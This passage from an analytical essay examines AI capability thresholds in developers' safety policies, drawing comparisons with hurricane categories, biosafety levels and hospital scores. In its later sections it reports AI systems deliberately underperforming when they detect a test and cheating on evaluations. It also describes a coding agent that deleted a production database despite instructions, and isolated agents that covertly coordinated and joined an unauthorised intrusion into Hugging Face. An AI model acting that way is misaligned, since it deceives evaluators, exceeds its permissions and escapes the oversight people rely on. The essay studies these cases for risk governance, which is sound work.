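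The fivefold rule matches Anthropic's doubling only if the fivefold pace lasts exactly three months and the doubled pace lasts exactly a year. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a whole year would gain three extra years of progress without ever triggering the fivefold rule. Anterola and colleagues intend the rule as a minimum, and companies could adopt a stricter one, but on this point it is much weaker than Anthropic's existing rule.

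It also looks backwards. Researchers built Mythos Preview before they could use it, so its score cannot reflect any help it later gives them.

### Would a public number be better?

The main argument for the ECI rule is that outsiders could check it. Anyone with the scores and release dates can repeat the calculation for any company. Anterola and colleagues argue that vague thresholds let one company adopt weaker conditions while claiming similar commitments, which puts pressure on the rest. If the threshold were a number set in advance, outsiders could see when a company weakened it.

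An index score also reveals little about how a company trains its models. METR was able to publish the growth of Anthropic's index even though Anthropic withheld most of the other evidence.

But the check is only as reliable as the scores. The scores for Mythos Preview are imprecise because they come from Anthropic's own version of the index and Anterola and colleagues had to read them off a document. A company could also delay releasing a model to lower its apparent rate of progress. Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits for such cases, which would make the rule more complicated to enforce.

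They defend the use of benchmarks because the rule needs only the rate of improvement. An index can miss important abilities and still show that progress has sped up, and earlier work found that the index's slope depends little on which benchmarks it includes. However, METR's figures for Anthropic's progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. This uncertainty matters a great deal for a threshold of 2, which falls within that range, but hardly at all for a threshold of 5. A high threshold therefore avoids arguments about measurement, but it is reached later.

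The cause of the acceleration is difficult to establish from outside, and the ECI rule does not depend on it. Anterola and colleagues also reasonably argue that if AI improves five times as fast as before, defenders have less time to prepare for new cyber and biological threats, whatever the cause.

A general rate still cannot show which danger is growing, and Anterola and colleagues apply the index only to AI research. They use the simulated attack for cyber and decline to set a number for biology, because they found no existing biological test that is difficult enough for current models, accepted across companies, and broad enough to cover the whole process of making a weapon.

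### General scores as a screen

A general score can be useful without deciding which safeguards a model needs. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, uses general scores to decide when closer testing is due. A developer can rely on cheap tests as long as its models meet three conditions:

1. They score below a set limit on every one of several general benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and programming.
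2. They score below a set limit on every one of several inexpensive tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
3. The developer has not trained them specially on biological or chemical data.

If any condition fails, the developer must run detailed tests for each dangerous capability, and the results determine the safeguards. A high score for one capability is enough to trigger safeguards, even if the other scores are low. The third condition covers specialised models whose general scores might look harmless. After the first round of detailed tests, the developer repeats them at least every six months, and also tests any model trained with at least four times the effective computation of the last one tested.

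The template's limits are deliberately low. A false alarm at this stage adds some testing time but does not keep a harmless model from its users, whereas a missed alarm could be serious because the developer would skip the tests that might have revealed the danger.

The example limits refer to the best models of early 2024, so this screen would no longer be useful to the leading companies. They could use a general score to decide when an old assessment is out of date. Anthropic's policy requires a new risk analysis when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has analysed, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant. If the condition were a fixed rise on a public index, outsiders could check it, and a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary analysis.

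## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Anthropic modeled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels that set how securely laboratories handle each pathogen, and several researchers have compared AI policies with the rules for aircraft and nuclear plants. Published comparisons with hurricane categories are rare. The parallels below with storms, readiness levels and hospital scores are inferences from those fields' histories unless attributed to a named author.

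Turchin and Denkenberger come closest to a hurricane comparison in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, where they liken their scale of global disasters to the hurricane categories and the Torino scale for asteroids. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sorts the harm an AI system might do into six levels, with past events as examples. Hurricane Katrina is at level 3, above a plane crash and below the Iraq War. Such scales can help people agree on how large a disaster a threshold should prevent, but a developer still has to work out whether a particular model could cause one that large.

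Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set limits on the harm itself. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI developers mostly set limits on capability instead. A capability threshold can show that harm is possible, but it often doesn't account for outside conditions that affect how likely the harm is.

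### The same model in different settings

A model's danger depends on who uses it, which tools it can operate and how well its targets are defended, just as a storm's surge depends on the coast it hits. Several authors have made this argument. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts convened at Oxford, calls for evaluations to cover users' abilities and the wider threat as well as the model. It suggests that government AI institutes supply some of this information, since companies are not always best placed to collect it.

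Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on loss of control for the research organisation Apollo Research, divide the setting into three parts:

1. The deployment context is the place and purpose. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less risk than the same model in a targeting system.
2. Affordances are the means a model has to affect the world, such as an email account or access to cloud servers.
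3. Permissions determine what it may do with them. A model with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish any.

The harm a model causes can depend as much on how it is deployed as on the model itself. The illustrative $67.9 billion of extra cyber damage that Anterola and colleagues calculated assumes public access. To bring the damage below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what they would have with public access, and the model's test scores would not change.

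According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt the patient, and how many patients are exposed. An AI capability test estimates, at most, something like the first of these.

The comparison with a coastline has limits. The sea floor off Texas will be much the same next year, but users can connect a model to new tools the day after its developer tests it. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can retrain it or remove its safeguards. But a developer can decide who gets access to a model, while forecasters cannot move a city out of a storm's path. This suggests rating each planned release of a model, much as surge maps rate each stretch of coast.

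### Parts that pass and combinations nobody has tested

Engineers can use readiness levels to approve every component of a spacecraft without checking how the components work together. Capability thresholds have the same gap. Stix and colleagues found that thresholds for single abilities usually do not cover abilities that compound, such as two that are dangerous together even when a model has only a moderate level of each. They found no consensus on how to account for such combinations.

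A proposed severity scale for AI incidents had a similar problem. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested the scale on ten incidents, rating each category of harm separately. Two incidents reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those ratings into a higher one. Hospital scores combine ratings by adding points, and the composite hurricane scale raises the category when two severe hazards occur together.

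Combinations of separate systems are harder to assess. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* warns that a collection of models might trigger a catastrophe. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about how much language models alone would help someone build a biological weapon. The risk is clearer when a user combines language models with specialised biological design tools, because together they can help at several steps.

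Chin compares failures of this kind to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading programs reacted to one very large sell order, and each program may have done what its owner intended. Together, the order and the reactions erased almost $1 trillion from the US stock market, which fell and recovered in less than half an hour.

Engineers responded to their version of the problem by rating each connection between components, which would be difficult with AI. A spacecraft's designers know which parts connect, and the list is fixed before launch. Users can combine AI models and tools freely. Twenty of them make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and new models and tools appear every month. Evaluators could test the most worrying combinations but could not certify every connection.

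### The top of the scale and the familiar number

AI tests stop distinguishing between the most capable models, just as the hurricane scale stops distinguishing between storms once they reach Category 5. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a well-known set of hacking exercises, as a basis for a threshold because the best models already score about 93 per cent.

The AI problem is worse in that evaluators have no finer measurement to report when a model gets nearly everything right on a test. Forecasters who find Category 5 too broad can still report the wind speed, but evaluators have to write a harder test and then work out how its results relate to the old ones.

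The hurricane category also remained popular after forecasters began directing attention elsewhere. 99% Invisible's *Category 6* notes that people now use it as shorthand for damage of all kinds, including election results. It is harder to say whether this lesson applies to AI, because no AI score is nearly as well known. The audience also differs, since AI safeguards depend on companies and regulators rather than millions of households. The closest equivalent may be the training-computation thresholds that lawmakers have already written into statutes, which could remain in force long after better measures exist.

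### An incomplete list and a thin record

Meteorologists know what a hurricane can do, and they measure it in miles per hour, feet and inches. *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* makes a similar point about biosafety. The people who wrote the biosafety levels could list specific pathogens for each one, while those writing the higher AI levels had to describe systems that did not exist yet.

*Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* tries to translate the biological criteria, suggesting that a pathogen's ability to infect and spread might correspond to whether, and how quickly, a model can copy itself. This comparison could be useful for assessing a model that escapes its developer's control. But a model could help someone make a weapon without copying itself, so it would miss much of what developers worry about.

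Experts have not agreed on the list of dangerous abilities either. Stix and colleagues compared two documents that many experts helped write, the International AI Safety Report and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both link loss of control to deception, self-replication and AI research, among other abilities. The report also lists persuasion and hacking, while the code includes tendencies such as seeking power and resisting changes to a model's goals. Some dangers do not come from a model's abilities. Chin, for example, includes environmental harm from data centres' energy use, which no capability test could detect.

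A complete list would not be enough by itself. Everyone knew that hurricanes bring rain, yet the American category never measured it.

The fields also differ in how much people can learn from past harm. Portsmouth's hospital had about three serious events a day to use in comparing alarm rules. Caputo and colleagues expect cybersecurity to offer the best record for AI, because reporting systems already exist and attackers should break into weak systems before they can break into well-defended ones, so small harms would give warning of larger ones.

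This is plausible, but the record is poor even for ordinary cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 and an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, 30 times as much. The two figures cover different places and costs, and the FBI counts only what victims report. It would be hard to find the effect of a new model in such data unless the effect was very large.

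There is even less evidence on biological weapons, and there are almost no loss-of-control incidents to count. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to cost. Their estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and every scenario was more severe than anything that had happened.

Near misses could supply some of the missing evidence if a scale gives them enough weight. One of the ten incidents in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* was a security flaw in a platform for AI agents. It rated only 2 or 3 for the harm it did but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited it. A scale based on actual harm leaves out the most informative events for dangers that have never fully materialised.

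The reference point for AI risk can also move, whereas the wind speed that makes a storm a hurricane stays at 74 mph from year to year. Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI developers judge how much risk a model adds compared with an earlier model or a competitor's. Each new model might then add little risk while the total keeps growing.

### Models that change, and tests they may recognise

American forecasters took nearly four decades to remove storm surge from the hurricane scale after adding it. AI capabilities can change within months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed all ten attempts at a simulated network attack. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack six times in ten. A committee that waited several years for results before correcting an AI threshold would be correcting it for models no longer in use.

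Developers can also change a model's profile, whereas nobody can change a hurricane's. Morris and colleagues suggest that training a model on problems with checkable answers may make it more uneven. Patients' conditions also change, so hospitals repeat their measurements, every hour if necessary. This would work for AI too if developers repeated their tests whenever they retrained a model or gave it new tools. It would not cover changes that other people make to a model after its weights are public.

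Another difficulty is that an AI model may respond differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas the air pressure in a storm is the same whether or not an aircraft is there to record it.

Suppose a model can complete an attack in 60 per cent of attempts but deliberately fails whenever it detects a test. If it detects half the tests, evaluators will measure a success rate of 30 per cent. More attempts would make that figure more precise but no closer to 60, because averaging reduces random errors and this error always lowers the score.

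A trigger that fires after a single success is harder to evade. If the model had an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising each attempt as a test, it would still succeed at least once in ten attempts 97 per cent of the time. At a 90 per cent chance of recognition, that falls to 46 per cent. But attempts at the same test look alike, so the model might well recognise all of them or none. If it recognised all of them, the trigger would never fire.

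Caputo and colleagues treat test results as lower bounds on ability, partly because evaluators may not have given the model enough resources. In the network attack, performance improved by up to 59 per cent when evaluators let models process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million, and it showed no sign of levelling off. A success is better evidence than a failure, but evaluators still have to check how the model achieved it, since AI systems have sometimes cheated to get high scores.

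A general score could help detect hidden abilities. If a model did much worse on hacking tests than its general score predicted, evaluators would have a reason to look more closely. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, such as a developer leaving cyberattack material out of the training data. This comparison would miss a model that underperformed on every test, because there would be no gap.

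### How harm happens should decide the rule

If any one of several abilities is enough to cause a harm, the strongest ability matters most, so the highest-value rule fits and an average does not. An average also fails when the harm requires all of the abilities, because the weakest one is then the limit and the lowest-value rule fits.

This can be stated more exactly if the scores are probabilities. Let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the chance of success by route *i*, or at step *i* once the earlier steps have succeeded. Then:

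P(at least one route works) ≥ highest *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

P(every step works) ≤ lowest *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

The two simple rules therefore err in opposite directions. Using the highest value can miss a danger that comes from many mediocre routes. An attacker with ten independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, has a 65 per cent chance overall, but the highest value is only 10 per cent. Using the lowest value can cause a false alarm about a long chain of steps. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the attacker has only a 35 per cent chance of finishing, but the lowest value is 90 per cent.

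In the simulated network attack, an official could not have told from the average number of steps completed which models could finish the attack. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but Mythos Preview finished three times as often. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that these two models really differ.

Taking the highest or lowest of a model's scores across abilities also requires a common scale, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to be as good at persuasion as at hacking. A policy can avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each ability and joining the thresholds with "and" or "or".

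| How the harm happens | Rule for scores | Rule for thresholds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one ability is enough | highest value | A or B | entering a network by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw |
| All the abilities are necessary | lowest value | A and B | completing the successive phases of an attack |
| Several routes each require several abilities | lowest value within each route, then the highest across routes | (A and B) or (C and D) | two different ways to make a weapon |
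| A strength is harmful because of a weakness | none of these | high A and low B | an agent that can alter a database but does not follow instructions reliably |

The third row covers combinations of abilities that single-ability thresholds usually omit. A policy could require safeguards when a model reaches a moderate level on both A and B, even if neither level alone would be alarming.

The fourth row covers a different kind of danger, in which harm becomes more likely as an ability gets worse. Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that deleted a company's entire production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. Greater reliability would have made that system safer, so any rule that treats more ability as more danger is wrong in such cases.

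### Are uneven systems safer?

Morris and colleagues argue that a very uneven system may be less likely to escape human control because a specialist might be unable to carry out a complicated plan that draws on several fields. In terms of the table, they treat loss of control as a harm that requires several abilities together.

On that assumption, the argument works for two systems with the same average score, but not for unevenness in general. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on three necessary abilities is more uneven than one that scores 0.7 on all three, and it is also more dangerous. A low score on an essential ability limits the danger, whatever the other scores are.

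Morris and colleagues also describe how unevenness could increase risk. A system with superhuman ability in a narrow field but little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. That could cause a serious accident even if the system could not escape human control.

The main objection is that other models or people could supply the missing abilities. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that human-level general ability may first appear in a group of specialised AI agents rather than in one system. In their example, one agent finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends and a fourth coordinates the work. Together they produce a financial analysis that none could produce alone. Testing each agent separately would not reveal what the group can do, and the group might become dangerous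 without anyone noticing.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a numerical example in an economic model of firms. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The model combines the two skills with the harmonic mean, which heavily penalises a weak skill, so each person alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. Copies of a single AI model gain nothing from being combined because they all have the same weaknesses.

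The model is about what firms produce, but the same reasoning applies to a harmful plan. The table uses invented scores for three abilities the plan requires. The partner scores 0.3 for planning and 0.9 for the other two.

| System | Planning | Hacking | Persuasion | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model, alone or with copies | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Uneven model, alone or with copies | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
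| Uneven model and partner, each doing what it does best | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Uneven model and partner, with their scores averaged | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The uneven model is much safer than the even model when working alone. It becomes more dangerous than the even model if it has a partner and they divide the work perfectly. If the pair only reaches the average of its members' abilities, as in the economic model, the uneven model remains slightly less dangerous. The argument therefore depends on how well AI systems work together.

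The evidence on coordination between AI agents is mixed. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which groups of agents failed 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks, and in which adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to such coordination.

But in July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another discovered a shared store of software packages. They turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the agents would be graded. Some 700 agents then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate on something harmful without anyone arranging it. It does not show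 that they made up for one another's weaknesses, which the objection requires.

People could also fill the gaps. Morris and colleagues expect a system's dependence on people to bring more human oversight. That is reasonable when the person understands the whole plan, but Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of agents that sets its own objectives and hires human experts only for narrow tasks. An expert who completes one of these tasks may not know what it is for.

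Unevenness is therefore a weak reason to relax safeguards, unless a developer can also control which people and tools a model works with. Which weaknesses count also matters. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* discusses an advanced milestone that might require AI to overcome every weakness relative to people, including in vision. AI could probably automate AI research completely before reaching that point. If a trigger for automated research used the lowest score across all human abilities, poor vision could keep it from firing even after AI systems had taken over the research.
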